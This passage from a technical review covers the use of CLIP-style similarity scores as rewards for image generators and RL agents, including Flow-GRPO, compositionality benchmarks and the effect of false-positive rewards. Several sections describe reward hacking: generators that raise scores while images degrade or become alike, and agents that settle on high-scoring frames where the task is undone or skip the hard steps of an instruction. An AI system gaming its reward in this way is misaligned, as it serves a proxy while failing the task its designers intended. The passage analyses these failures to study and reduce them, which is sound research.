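where c is the prompt, xₜ the image with t steps left, and x₀ the finished picture. A picture with a high reward makes all the steps that led to it more likely.

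Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a text-generating model, rather than the CLIP score to measure whether pictures matched their prompts. LLaVA described each picture, and a second model compared the description with the prompt. The generator learned to draw scenes such as a dolphin riding a bike, which it had never managed before training. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, though nobody had asked for this. Black and colleagues suggest this happened because animals doing human activities are more often drawn than photographed, or because LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the reward favoured cartoons.

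### Adding chance to a fixed process

Many newer generators are flow models, which normally use no randomness after the initial noise. The same noise and prompt always lead to the same picture, so the model has no alternative steps to explore. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) both solve this by adding noise during generation and then using GRPO to compare pictures made from the same prompt.

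A flow model works with mixtures of picture and noise,

x = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

where t falls from 1 to 0 during generation. The network predicts v, the noise minus the picture, and an ordinary step of length h changes x to x − hv. The random version in *Flow-GRPO* is

x − h(v + (σ²/2t)n) + σ√h ε

Here ε is fresh random noise, σ sets its strength, and n = x + (1 − t)v. By the definitions of x and v, n is the network's estimate of the noise in the image. The step adds new noise and removes some of the predicted noise to compensate. In the limit of small steps, the distribution of images stays the same.

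Training requires many pictures, but they don't have to be of the best quality. Liu and colleagues generated each training picture in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Xue and colleagues start all the pictures in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise had made training video generators unstable.

Both methods give every step in generating a picture the same advantage, although some steps may have helped and others hurt. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models*, add randomness at only one step at a time. All the pictures in a group are identical up to that step, so any difference in reward must come from the randomness added there.

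### Training on the CLIP score itself

Xue and colleagues ran the most direct test of the CLIP score as a reward for images, using it alone to train Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their reinforcement learning method raised the average score on 1,000 test prompts from 0.363 to 0.421, compared with 0.381 for DDPO and 0.418 for ReFL, which adjusts the generator by following the gradient of the reward. Their method therefore had almost no advantage over ReFL for this reward, although it also works with rewards that have no gradient. Because the CLIP score served as both reward and measure, the increase doesn't show that the pictures match their prompts better.

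Xue and colleagues also combined the CLIP score with HPS, a model trained on human ratings of images. Such preference models are easy to confuse with the CLIP score, but results with them are not evidence about the plain CLIP score. PickScore, for example, starts from a CLIP encoder but is trained further on people's choices between two pictures for the same prompt, so it responds to visual quality as well as to how well the image matches the prompt. The LAION aesthetics predictor uses CLIP's image embeddings to predict people's ratings and ignores the prompt.

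The next table includes GenEval, which uses an object detector to check which objects are in a picture and their number, colour and position. It is a more independent test of whether pictures match their prompts.

| Generator | Reward | HPS | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS and CLIP score | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
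| FLUX | None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| FLUX | HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| FLUX | HPS and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

After training with HPS alone, FLUX followed prompts less accurately than before. Adding the CLIP score reversed this and raised the model's GenEval score slightly above its original level. For Stable Diffusion, adding it didn't change the GenEval score. Xue and colleagues also report that HPS alone produced unnatural, "oily" pictures and that the CLIP score helped keep them realistic. They add the two normalized advantages rather than the raw rewards, so the reward with the larger spread doesn't dominate.

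Training an image generator to match its prompts more closely can make its pictures more alike. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) tracked the CLIP score while training Stable Diffusion with DDPO and with its own method. After 25,600 reward evaluations, both methods had made the pictures less diverse, though the new method had a smaller effect.

### Comparing a prompt with near misses

A student project at Stanford tried to make the CLIP score more sensitive to details. For a prompt such as "a red book and a yellow vase", a language model writes six to ten minimally altered versions, for instance with the colours swapped. The reward is the image's CLIP score for the true prompt minus its average score for the altered ones. Like a softmax over negative prompts, this subtraction removes anything that raises all the scores equally, such as general image quality.

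The students first tested the raw score on 100 pictures with known captions. It ranked the true caption above all six altered versions only 36% of the time. They conclude that subtracting the average score of the other captions improves discrimination, but this test does not measure that, because the subtraction cannot change how the seven captions rank for one picture. Training depends on how different pictures rank for one prompt, which the subtraction can change.

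The students then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for one pass through 5,600 prompts. Neither reward rose much or produced clearly better pictures. The score for matching colours and other attributes to the right objects was 0.387 before training, 0.389 with the plain CLIP score and 0.392 with the subtraction. The corresponding scores for spatial relations in two and three dimensions were 0.274, 0.288 and 0.281. The students blame CLIP's weakness at such distinctions and the short training. Since the plain CLIP reward barely rose either, the results may reflect the training more than the new reward.

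A reward that checks the details can do much better. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GenEval's own rules as the reward, and its accuracy on the relative position of objects rose from 24% to 99%. The improvement partly carried over to a different benchmark, where the model's score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545. Liu and colleagues used a newer generator and far more training than the students, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the reward.

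### When higher scores mean worse pictures

If training runs too long or optimizes the reward too strongly, the reward can keep rising while the results get worse, which is called over-optimization or reward hacking. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse, in which the pictures become too similar. In an extreme case, *PRDP* (2024) trained a generator using DDPO with the LAION aesthetics predictor as the reward. The generator made similar pictures for all the prompts, which were names of different animals.

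The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the original generator. In *Flow-GRPO*, each step of the original and the trained model is a normal distribution with the same spread, so the KL divergence between them is

‖difference between the two means‖² / (2σ²h)

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without this penalty. DeQA, a model that rates image quality, gave the original generator 4.07:

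| Reward | Penalty | Score on the trained task | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval rules | No | 95% | 2.77 |
| GenEval rules | Yes | 95% | 4.01 |
| Accuracy of written text | No | 93% | 3.66 |
| Accuracy of written text | Yes | 92% | 4.06 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 |

The penalty preserved image quality and barely lowered the task score, but training took longer. With PickScore, quality held up even without the penalty, but different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures.

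Xue and colleagues left out the penalty because it made little difference in their tests. Their main rewards for images were HPS and the CLIP score, and HPS already takes visual quality into account. But a loss of diversity would not show up in the scores they report, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Some diversity would be lost even with a perfect reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that this loss follows from maximising the expected reward. Suppose a generator can make two equally likely pictures, with scores of 0.35 and 0.34. It gets the highest average score by always making the first. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy instead multiplies each picture's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At β = 0.01, it makes the first picture 73% of the time and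 the second 27%.

A second remedy limits individual updates. Like PPO, GRPO divides a step's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and stops reinforcing a good step once this ratio exceeds an upper limit. *GRPO-Guard* found that in *Flow-GRPO* the ratio never reached that limit, so the limit did not prevent overconfident updates.

The formula for a normal distribution suggests why. If training shifts the mean of a step by d standard deviations, the logarithm of the ratio averages −d²/2 and has a standard deviation of d. An image has thousands of numbers, so tiny changes in each can add up to a large d. At d = 4, the ratio exceeds 1 only about 2% of the time. GRPO-Guard corrects this bias so that the upper and lower limits take effect about equally often. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images for each of two tasks, GenEval and text rendering, and clearly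 preferred GRPO-Guard's images to those of the uncorrected methods. In a text-rendering test, GRPO-Guard also learned much faster than *Flow-GRPO* with a KL penalty.

A third remedy is to combine rewards, as Xue and colleagues did with HPS and the CLIP score. One can also use the CLIP score only as a check, since it loses most of its value for that purpose once it is part of the reward. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) trained generators on GenEval and found that the CLIP score rose as well, which suggests that the improvement was real. Late in training, PickScore fell slightly, perhaps because GenEval favours simple pictures that its detector can easily recognise.

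Most of this evidence concerns rewards other than the CLIP score. The garbled captions are still the clearest case of over-optimizing the CLIP score itself. *PAST* (2026) calls over-optimization an unresolved problem for image generators in general. It adds rewards at intermediate denoising steps so that the generator depends less on the score of the finished picture.

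## What a single similarity score cannot distinguish

In one short experiment, training an image generator on the CLIP score barely improved its ability to give objects the right colours and positions. The same weakness affects rewards for robots. For the goal "the red cube is stacked on the green cube", a picture with the green cube on top should get a low score, but it may get a high one because it contains the same cubes and fits most of the sentence. Similarity scores also do badly when the goal depends on a small object, such as a peg in a hole, or on the order of events, such as stirring a soup before pouring it. Different training, or comparing parts of the image with parts of the sentence, can help with relations, and higher resolution can help with small objects, but a single frame can't show what happened before it.

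### Same words, different arrangement

*Winoground* (2022) is an early test of whether a model can match photographs to captions that differ only in word order. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions, such as "there are two people and three windows" and "there are three people and two windows". CLIP picked the right caption for both photographs in 30.8% of the examples. It picked the right photograph for both captions, which is closer to how a reward is used, in only 10.5%. Guessing would give 25% on either measure. CLIP's group score, the share of examples with no mistakes in either direction, was 8%, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people.

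*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test called ARO, with more than 50,000 cases. One task was to choose between captions like "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right 56% of the time for spatial relations and 61% for verbs, where guessing would give 50%.

To find out why models did poorly on ARO, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image-search tests. Most models found the matching picture almost as often as before. CLIP's training is a similar search. If only one caption in a batch mentions a horse and grass, those two words are enough to match it with its picture. The researchers therefore added hard negatives to each batch, including captions with the words rearranged. The resulting model, NegCLIP, did much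 better on ARO.

Part of that improvement came from a flaw in the test. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that many wrong captions were so odd or ungrammatical that a model could reject them without the picture. Text-only models that rated plausibility or grammar beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten tasks from existing tests. For their own test, the researchers had ChatGPT write sensible wrong captions, then balanced the examples so that these text-only models had no advantage. They concluded that earlier tests had greatly overstated the benefit of hard negatives.

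### Nearly identical pictures

The two photographs in a *Winoground* example usually show different scenes, whereas an agent's frames all show the same scene. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026), a newer test, is closer to the agent's situation. Delisle and Perona used an image generator to make 1,776 pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as the colour of a tin. On average, only 8% of the pixels change, compared with about 97% in *Winoground* and similar tests.

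None of the 22 encoders tested beat guessing overall. The best, a version of SigLIP 2 (a newer relative of CLIP), had a group score of 13.9%, against 16.7% for guessing. The same model scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an earlier test whose paired pictures show different scenes. Encoders did best when a single object changed colour, with group scores between 17% and 52%. When two objects swapped colours, 21 of the 22 scored below 6%. The encoders could often detect which colours were present, but not which object had which colour.

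Delisle and Perona take scores this far below chance as a sign that the encoders systematically favour the wrong pairing. But an encoder would also score badly if it gave one picture a higher score whatever the caption, which is how *Winoground* explains the group scores of zero that most models got on photographs from the same series. An example with invented similarities shows why the difference matters for a reward:

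| | Picture with red on top | Picture with green on top |
|---|---|---|
| "the red cube is on the green cube" | 0.300 | 0.304 |
| "the green cube is on the red cube" | 0.296 | 0.303 |

With the first sentence as the task prompt, the wrong picture gets a higher reward than the right one. If the program subtracts the score for the second sentence, the reward is 0.004 for the right picture and 0.001 for the wrong one. Using the swapped sentence as a negative prompt therefore helps if the encoder's main fault is a general bias towards one picture, but not if the encoder actually matches the sentences to the wrong pictures. The group score does not distinguish between these two faults.

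Similarity scores can also be biased toward particular words in a caption. In tests with pairs of objects, a small CLIP model picked the right caption 92% of the time when the correct word was "on", but only 22% of the time when it was "under". A high score for "the red cube on the green cube" may partly reflect a bias toward the word "on".

The differences in score are also small. The two pictures in a CompoSET pair have an average cosine similarity of 0.986 in CLIP's image space, which puts their embeddings √(2 − 2 × 0.986) ≈ 0.17 apart. If that difference pointed in a random direction in a 512-dimensional space, it would typically change the similarity with a sentence by 0.17/√512 ≈ 0.007. Reaching the goal has to change the score by more than this to stand out reliably.

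### Negation and counting

A prompt such as "a gripper not touching the vase" may reward the robot for touching the vase. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models like CLIP typically give "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" almost the same embedding. Larger CLIP and SigLIP models have the same problem. One cause is that few training captions contain negations.

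It is safer to score "a gripper touching the vase" and subtract the result, as the driving reward did with its description of a collision. One could also set a threshold that this score must stay below. *SpaceVLM* (2025) found that images of the same kind of object cluster so tightly that a single similarity threshold can separate them from other images. It is probably much harder to separate a gripper that touches the vase from one that almost touches it.

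Counting is also unreliable. Changes in the number of objects were among the edits on which Delisle and Perona's encoders did worst.

### A peg inside one patch

Small objects cause problems even when the goal is simple. In their work on Reward-Zero, Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP's scores on a robot that inserts a peg into a hole. The peg is about 2 cm across, or about 7 pixels in the 224 by 224 image that CLIP receives. Each pixel covers about 3 mm, so pushing the peg in by another millimetre moves it by about a third of a pixel.

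The encoder, ViT-B/32, divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels (about 9 cm) wide. If the peg covers 7 by 7 pixels, it fills about 5% of a patch and 0.1% of the image. It can move up to 25 pixels, or about 7 cm, without leaving the patch.

The first layer turns the patch's 3,072 colour values into a vector of 768 numbers, which can still contain some information about the peg's position within the patch. But that information also has to survive all the later layers and the final compression into one embedding for the whole image, and matching web captions rarely depends on such small details.

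Zhang and colleagues suggest ViT-B/16, which uses patches 16 pixels wide. The peg would then fill 19% of a patch instead of 5%, but it would still be only 7 pixels wide. Cropping the image around the hole to a quarter of its width would make the peg 28 pixels wide, if the camera's resolution is high enough. But the program would need to know where the hole is, and the robot could move out of the cropped area.

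Resolution doesn't explain every failure on fine details. The humanoid's crossed arms probably covered far more pixels than the peg, yet the robot never learned that pose.

A similarity score can also be less sensitive to a detail when the prompt is long. Delisle and Perona lengthened their captions from about 4 to about 25 tokens while still changing the same phrase, and most encoders' group scores fell by two or three points. DreamLIP, an encoder trained on detailed captions, was hardly affected. *Long Story Short* (2025) reports that performance on long captions and performance on relations reinforce each other. With most encoders, it makes sense to leave background description out of the prompt.

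### Goals that depend on order

"Stir the soup, then pour it" describes a sequence of actions. If the reward scores each frame separately, two episodes with the same frames in a different order earn the same undiscounted return. Discounting changes the totals, but not in a way that reflects the order in the sentence. "Walk without stumbling" poses a similar problem, because a frame of a robot that has recovered from a stumble looks like any other frame of walking.

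Rocamonde and colleagues limited their experiments to goals that a single image can show, and suggested video encoders for other tasks. A video encoder can detect movement and order, but not if it only averages the frames' embeddings, as one version of MineCLIP did. If a frame of stirring has the embedding (1, 0) and a frame of pouring has (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) in either order, so no later step can recover which came first. A transformer can tell the two videos apart if it adds a different position vector to each frame's embedding before combining them. Without position vectors, attention followed by averaging would also give the same result for both orders.

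An encoder that can represent the order of events may still not have learned to use it. If only one video in a training batch shows soup, the encoder can match it with its caption without encoding whether the stirring came first. To learn order, the encoder also needs videos long enough to include both events, and MineCLIP's 16-frame windows probably weren't.

Longer videos make brief mistakes harder to detect. A half-second stumble takes up 1% of a 50-second walk, so it hardly changes an average over the whole video. Scoring short stretches and keeping the lowest score would be more sensitive to a stumble, but also to a single inaccurate score.

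For ordered tasks, a simpler solution is to split the goal into stages, as MARVL and CLIP-Motion do for robot arms. The program rewards similarity to "a spoon stirring soup" until that stage is complete, then switches to "soup pouring into a bowl". The stage number records what has already happened, which a single frame doesn't show. The policy also needs this number, since the right action for the same image may depend on the stage. This works best if each stage ends in a visible change. Stirring has no obvious end, so the program might need a timer. Splitting doesn't help with "walk without stumbling", which has no separate stages.

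### Do larger encoders help?

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger and more capable models to overcome most of CLIP's limitations as a reward. Their own evidence was the kneeling experiment, in which only the largest encoder worked. CompoSET provides a broader comparison. The table gives group scores in percent for a smaller and a larger encoder from each of three families:

| Family | Smaller encoder | Larger encoder |
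|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on public data | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| SigLIP | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 11.3 | 13.9 |

Larger encoders did better in each family, but even the best scored below chance. DreamLIP scored 13.7% with a small image encoder and only 30 million training images. It was the only encoder to beat chance on swapped colours, at 18.6%. DreamLIP's training matches each image with several short parts of a detailed caption, so its results suggest that better captions can help at least as much as a larger model.

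The prediction looks better for models that generate text, which process the picture and the sentence together. Delisle and Perona had three of them choose between two captions and between two pictures in each of 200 examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a group score of 42.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 13%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 12%. None of the three was among the strongest models available when the study came out.

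### Changing the training

If the training objective is at fault, training with hard negatives, as NegCLIP does, should fix the problem. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that NegCLIP chose correctly 75% of the time on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, compared with 62% for CLIP. On CompoSET, where the pictures change too, NegCLIP's group score was only 7.0%. Delisle and Perona compare this with 7.8% for a CLIP model with smaller patches and conclude that hard negatives don't help there. But a CLIP model with the same patch size as NegCLIP scored 4.4%, so hard negatives may help slightly.

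Delisle and Perona attribute the poor result to NegCLIP's training, which altered only the captions. But altering the pictures as well may not be enough. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP with both altered captions and altered pictures as hard negatives. Its group score rose from 37% to 58% on BiVLC, whose pictures resemble the training data, but only from 1.4% to 1.9% on new computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

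*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) takes an approach closer to DreamLIP's. It adds training losses based on noun phrases, so the encoder has to match parts of a caption as well as the whole.

### Is one vector enough?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no amount of training can fix the problem, because one vector per image cannot represent both the objects and how their properties pair up. Their proof first derives that the best embedding for a picture of two objects points in the direction of the sum of the objects' own embeddings. Giving an object a colour adds a small amount of that colour's text embedding. Up to scaling, a red car and a black ball together then have the embedding

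(1 − δ)(car + ball) + p·red + q·black

where δ, p and q are numbers. A black car and a red ball have exactly the same embedding, because the sum doesn't record which colour belongs to which object.

They use a similar argument for negation. If "not x" must be as far as possible from "x", its embedding is −x. Then (−x)·(−y) = x·y, so "not a dog" and "not a car" are no more similar than "a dog" and "a car", even though almost everything fits both negated descriptions.

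The proof is weakest at its first step, which requires the best possible scores. To recognise the objects, an embedding only has to score higher with the right words than with the wrong ones. An embedding that differs slightly from the sum could still identify both objects and use the remaining directions to record which colour belongs to which object.

CLIP's image embeddings do seem to contain this information. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of pictures with two coloured shapes. The classifiers named the colour of a given shape correctly 96% of the time, where guessing among eight colours would give 12%. With many objects in the picture, accuracy fell to about 60%. CLIP picked the right caption for these pictures only 58% of the time, so the information was in the image embeddings but was not aligned with the text embeddings.

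Koishigarina and colleagues trained a matrix A to align the text embedding g with the image embedding s, and used s·(Ag) in place of s·g. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95%, including on combinations of colour and shape that were not in the training data. This correction would add very little computation to a reward, because the program could compute Ag once and then score frames as fast as before.

But the matrix may work only for the kind of picture it was trained on. Miranda and colleagues trained a small transformer on CLIP's whole-image and whole-sentence embeddings of ordinary photographs, and it didn't improve CLIP's score on their computer-generated scenes. This is less of a problem for a robot in a simulator, since the simulator can produce labelled training pictures of the same scene.

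### Comparing parts of the picture

Another approach is to keep the encoder and change the comparison. Miranda and colleagues cut each picture into many overlapping crops and split the sentence into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog". For each phrase, and for the whole sentence, the program finds the crop with the highest cosine similarity. The final score is the average of these similarities. The table gives group scores in percent on the computer-generated scenes, in which two objects swap a property or the numbers of objects change. PE is Perception Encoder, another relative of CLIP:

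| Encoder | Whole image, average | Crops, average | Crops, colour | Crops, material | Crops, size | Crops, quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| PE, small | 8.5 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 55.5 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| PE, large | 3.8 | 52.9 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| SigLIP 2, small | 4.5 | 47.6 | 94.9 | 68.3 | 7.1 | 20.2 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

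The larger encoders were better overall than the smaller ones when scoring crops, mainly at recognising materials, but not when scoring whole images. A larger encoder may therefore help more when the comparison is better, though the larger encoders also use smaller patches, which could explain the difference.

The remaining failures make sense. Resizing a small ball's crop to fit the encoder makes it look like a large ball. The program also uses only the best crop for each phrase, so a second or third red cube adds little. The test didn't include spatial relations, but this method wouldn't solve the stacking task either, because "red cube" and "green cube" each match a crop whichever cube is on top.

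Scoring dozens of crops for every frame would also be slow. Miranda and colleagues' faster version runs each encoder once and trains a small transformer on the embeddings of individual patches and words. Trained on ordinary photographs, this version raised CLIP's score on the computer-generated scenes from 1.4% to 15.1% and small PE's from 8.5% to 30.0%.

Kang and colleagues tested a similar idea on spatial relations. They computed the cosine similarity of every image patch with every word, which gives a grid that preserves the layout of the picture and the order of the words. Because words like "left" have no visible counterpart, they replaced the rows for those words with fixed patterns. A small network, trained on about 20,000 examples, then turned the grid into a score. Accuracy rose from 31% to 64% on a test of spatial relations between pairs of objects, where guessing would give 25%,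 and from 42% to 49% on a negation test. Neither team used its method to train an agent.

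## What false rewards do to learning

An encoder that can't tell which of two cubes is on top may reward a robot for building the wrong stack. This is a false positive, and it guides the robot towards the wrong behaviour. The encoder may also fail to reward the right stack, a false negative, which leaves the robot with less guidance. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied both errors in games with long tasks. Their agents often did worse with similarity rewards than with only a bonus for exploring, and false positives did more harm than false negatives.

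### Why a good ranking can still mislead

An agent looks for the highest score, so an encoder's worst mistakes matter more than its average accuracy. Suppose that scores average 0.28 for frames of a finished task and 0.26 for other frames, and that both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. Given a random frame from each group, the encoder ranks them correctly 92% of the time. If the agent can reach ten frames that show the finished task and a million that don't, the highest score will typically be about 0.295 among the ten and 0.309 among the million. An agent that learns perfectly will therefore settle on a frame in which the task isn't done.

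This mistake doesn't average out, because the same frame gets the same score on every visit. It is also hard to detect in advance, because only about one unfinished frame in 5,000 scores higher than the best finished one, and a test on a few hundred frames would probably miss it. The agents that looked at the sky while hunting chickens had presumably found such frames.

*FoMo Rewards* (2023) turns text-generating models into reward functions and uses them to score hand-written policies, some of them designed to exploit the reward. The exploitative policies scored lower than the correct one. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not train an agent on the reward, and a trained agent might find exploits that the hand-written policies did not cover.

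Agents don't always exploit false rewards. In Google DeepMind's tests in a simulated home and on a phone, a rise in the encoder's reward never came with a fall in the true reward, at least within the training budget.

### Long lists of instructions

Huang and colleagues chose games in which the agent has to follow many instructions in order. They wrote 97 instructions by hand for *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Minigrid, a maze of simple shapes, the agent has to touch at least three objects in the right order in a nine-room building. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, it has to survive while following a fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond.

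Huang and colleagues tested two reward models. Pixl2R scores only the latest frame, using CLIP. ELLM- scores a short sequence of frames, using either CLIP with an added sequence network or the video encoder X-CLIP. The researchers fine-tuned the encoders on about 80,000 pairs of instructions and observations for Minigrid and Crafter, and about 300 for *Montezuma's Revenge*, so neither model was zero-shot.

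On test data, about 98% of the pairs that the CLIP versions accepted were correct in Crafter, 83% to 88% in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 70% to 73% in Minigrid. The Crafter figure may be too high. For ELLM-, the F1 score and recall in the same table imply about 76%, unless the researchers averaged the measures differently.

A pointer tracks the current instruction. The agent collects similarity rewards for that instruction until they total 2, and then the pointer moves to the next one. Because false positives count toward this total, they can also move the pointer before the agent has done what the instruction says.

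### Red pills, blue pills and missing steps

Huang and colleagues trace many false positives to two weaknesses of cosine similarity, one of which they call state entanglement. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share three of their four words, so their embeddings may be close together, although the actions lead to different outcomes. An agent that takes the wrong pill can then earn almost the full reward.

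The other weakness is composition insensitivity. An agent told to "tidy the room before leaving" may get a high score for doing only one of the two steps, or for doing them in the wrong order. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents often did the easiest part of an instruction, such as moving in the right direction, and skipped the harder actions that required good timing.

To test for these weaknesses, the researchers altered correct pairs of videos and instructions so that they no longer matched. They played videos backwards, added "do not" to instructions, joined two pairs and swapped the order of either the videos or the instructions, or cut off part of a joined pair. The reward models still gave the altered pairs high scores, as the compositionality tests would suggest.

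False rewards were also common during training. A map of rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge* showed that agents earned them across large areas of the game, including for falling off cliffs. For the other games, Huang and colleagues counted a reward as a false positive if it came before the agent reached the goal state. This probably overcounts false positives, because dense rewards are supposed to be given for progress before the goal.

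Their formal definition has a similar problem because it counts any positive reward for an unfulfilled instruction as false, which would include almost every step under a raw cosine reward. As discussed earlier, adding the same amount to the reward at every step does no harm in episodes of fixed length. Errors do harm when they give the wrong behaviour a higher reward than the right one.

### Worse than exploring alone

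For comparison, Huang and colleagues used DEIR, a method that rewards the agent for new observations and doesn't use the instructions. All agents learned with PPO and also received the game's sparse reward. The score combines success rates on the individual instructions and gives extra weight to progress on those that agents rarely complete:

| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
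|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Both similarity rewards did worse than DEIR, an exploration reward, in every game. Agents trained with them also did no better than agents with no added reward. In Minigrid, adding the similarity reward Pixl2R to DEIR cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3, below the 24.9 that agents scored without either reward.

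Encoder errors may not explain all of this. Huang and colleagues say the fixed list of instructions for Crafter made agents worse, partly because it didn't cover emergencies such as a zombie attack. Even a perfect reward for following those instructions might have lowered the score. Minigrid is better evidence, because the task itself is to touch the objects in the listed order. But its abstract shapes are especially difficult for an encoder pretrained on ordinary images, and Huang and colleagues found many false negatives there too.

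### Adding errors on purpose

To isolate the effect of false rewards, the researchers replaced the encoder's rewards with ones computed from the game's internal data. In one experiment, they either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added small rewards of 0.1 to the same percentage of irrelevant states. Adding false rewards lowered the final score more than removing correct ones.

This comparison is uneven because a game has many more irrelevant states than subgoals. With ten subgoals worth 1 each and 1,000 irrelevant states, a 10% error rate would remove a total reward of 1 if the errors were missed subgoals, or add a total of 10 if they were false rewards. The imbalance is realistic, though, since a real encoder also has many more chances to reward the wrong frame than to miss the right one.

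A second experiment used three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the agent had to leave through a particular door. Most agents received an exploration bonus called RND (Random Network Distillation), which rewards unfamiliar observations. The table shows averages over five runs. Learning speed is the area under the learning curve, so higher is better:

| Added reward | Reached the exit | Learning speed |
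|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.29 |
| RND | 100% | 0.55 |
| RND and correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.61 |
| RND and small rewards for coming near a subgoal | 73% | 0.18 |
| RND and instruction rewards in any order | 17% | 0.05 |

Agents trained with RND alone got no reward for following instructions, which is equivalent to a false negative for every instruction, yet they always reached the exit. Agents that also got small rewards for near misses often went to dead ends or fell off cliffs. Agents whose rewards ignored the order of the instructions did worse. They fixated on the last instruction, "walk left to the door", and didn't fetch the key that opens the door.

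These results are stronger evidence than the comparison of encoders, because only the reward changed and the researchers knew exactly which errors it contained. However, they come from one game, and learning speed with the near-miss rewards varied widely between runs. Agents given only the correct rewards also learned more slowly than RND agents, which found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope. The instructions led agents along a longer route with a ladder and a conveyor belt.

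### The theory of optimistic mistakes

Huang and colleagues begin their theory with how correct rewards for subgoals help learning. They compare learning without useful rewards to a random walk, which takes about D² steps to cover a distance D. Four subgoals that divide the distance evenly reduce this to 4 × (D/4)² steps, a quarter as many. This assumes that learning one subgoal after another leads fairly directly towards the final policy.

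One way to analyse errors in the similarity score is to treat it as an estimate of a state's value, meaning the return that the best policy would get from there. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, a state k steps away has a value of γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps away has a value of 0.61, and a state 10 steps away has a value of 0.90. If the agent has skipped a necessary key but still receives a score of 0.90, that false positive overestimates the state's value, because the agent has to go back for the key. A false negative underestimates the value.

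The next part uses heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, a framework that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2021. Let h(s) be the estimate for state s. The framework calls h pessimistic if, for every state,

h(s) ≤ maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ E h(s′)]

where E is the average over possible next states s′. In words, the estimate for a state must not exceed what the best next action would yield according to the same estimates. Suppose h is too high at s but not at any state that can follow. The right-hand side is then at most the true value of s, which is less than h(s), so one false positive breaks the condition.

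Pessimism matters because the upper bound on the return lost by using a learned policy includes two sums. The first adds up how far h falls below the true value along the best policy's path, and the second adds up how far h exceeds the best value under the modified reward along the learned policy's path. If h is pessimistic, the second sum is never positive and can be dropped from the bound. If h is too high in some places, the agent may seek them out, and the second sum can grow. Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives remove the limit on this error and slow learning, while false negatives leave the limit in place.

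The conclusion doesn't follow from the bound, because a higher upper bound allows a larger loss but doesn't show that one occurs. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, no policy can lose more than 1, however high the bound becomes. The bound also concerns how good a policy is, not how long it takes to learn.

False negatives can also break the condition, even when no estimate is too high. Suppose a state is correctly estimated at 0.98 and the only way forward is through a state with a true value of 0.99. If a false negative sets the second state's estimate to 0, the right-hand side for the first state becomes 0.99 × 0 = 0, which is less than 0.98, so the condition fails.

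The framework also reduces the discount factor when it adds h to the reward, whereas the paper's training procedure keeps it unchanged. The theory offers a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for the claim comes from the experiments.

### BiMI and its gains

Huang and colleagues designed a new reward, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), to reduce false positives at the cost of some extra false negatives. The formula is

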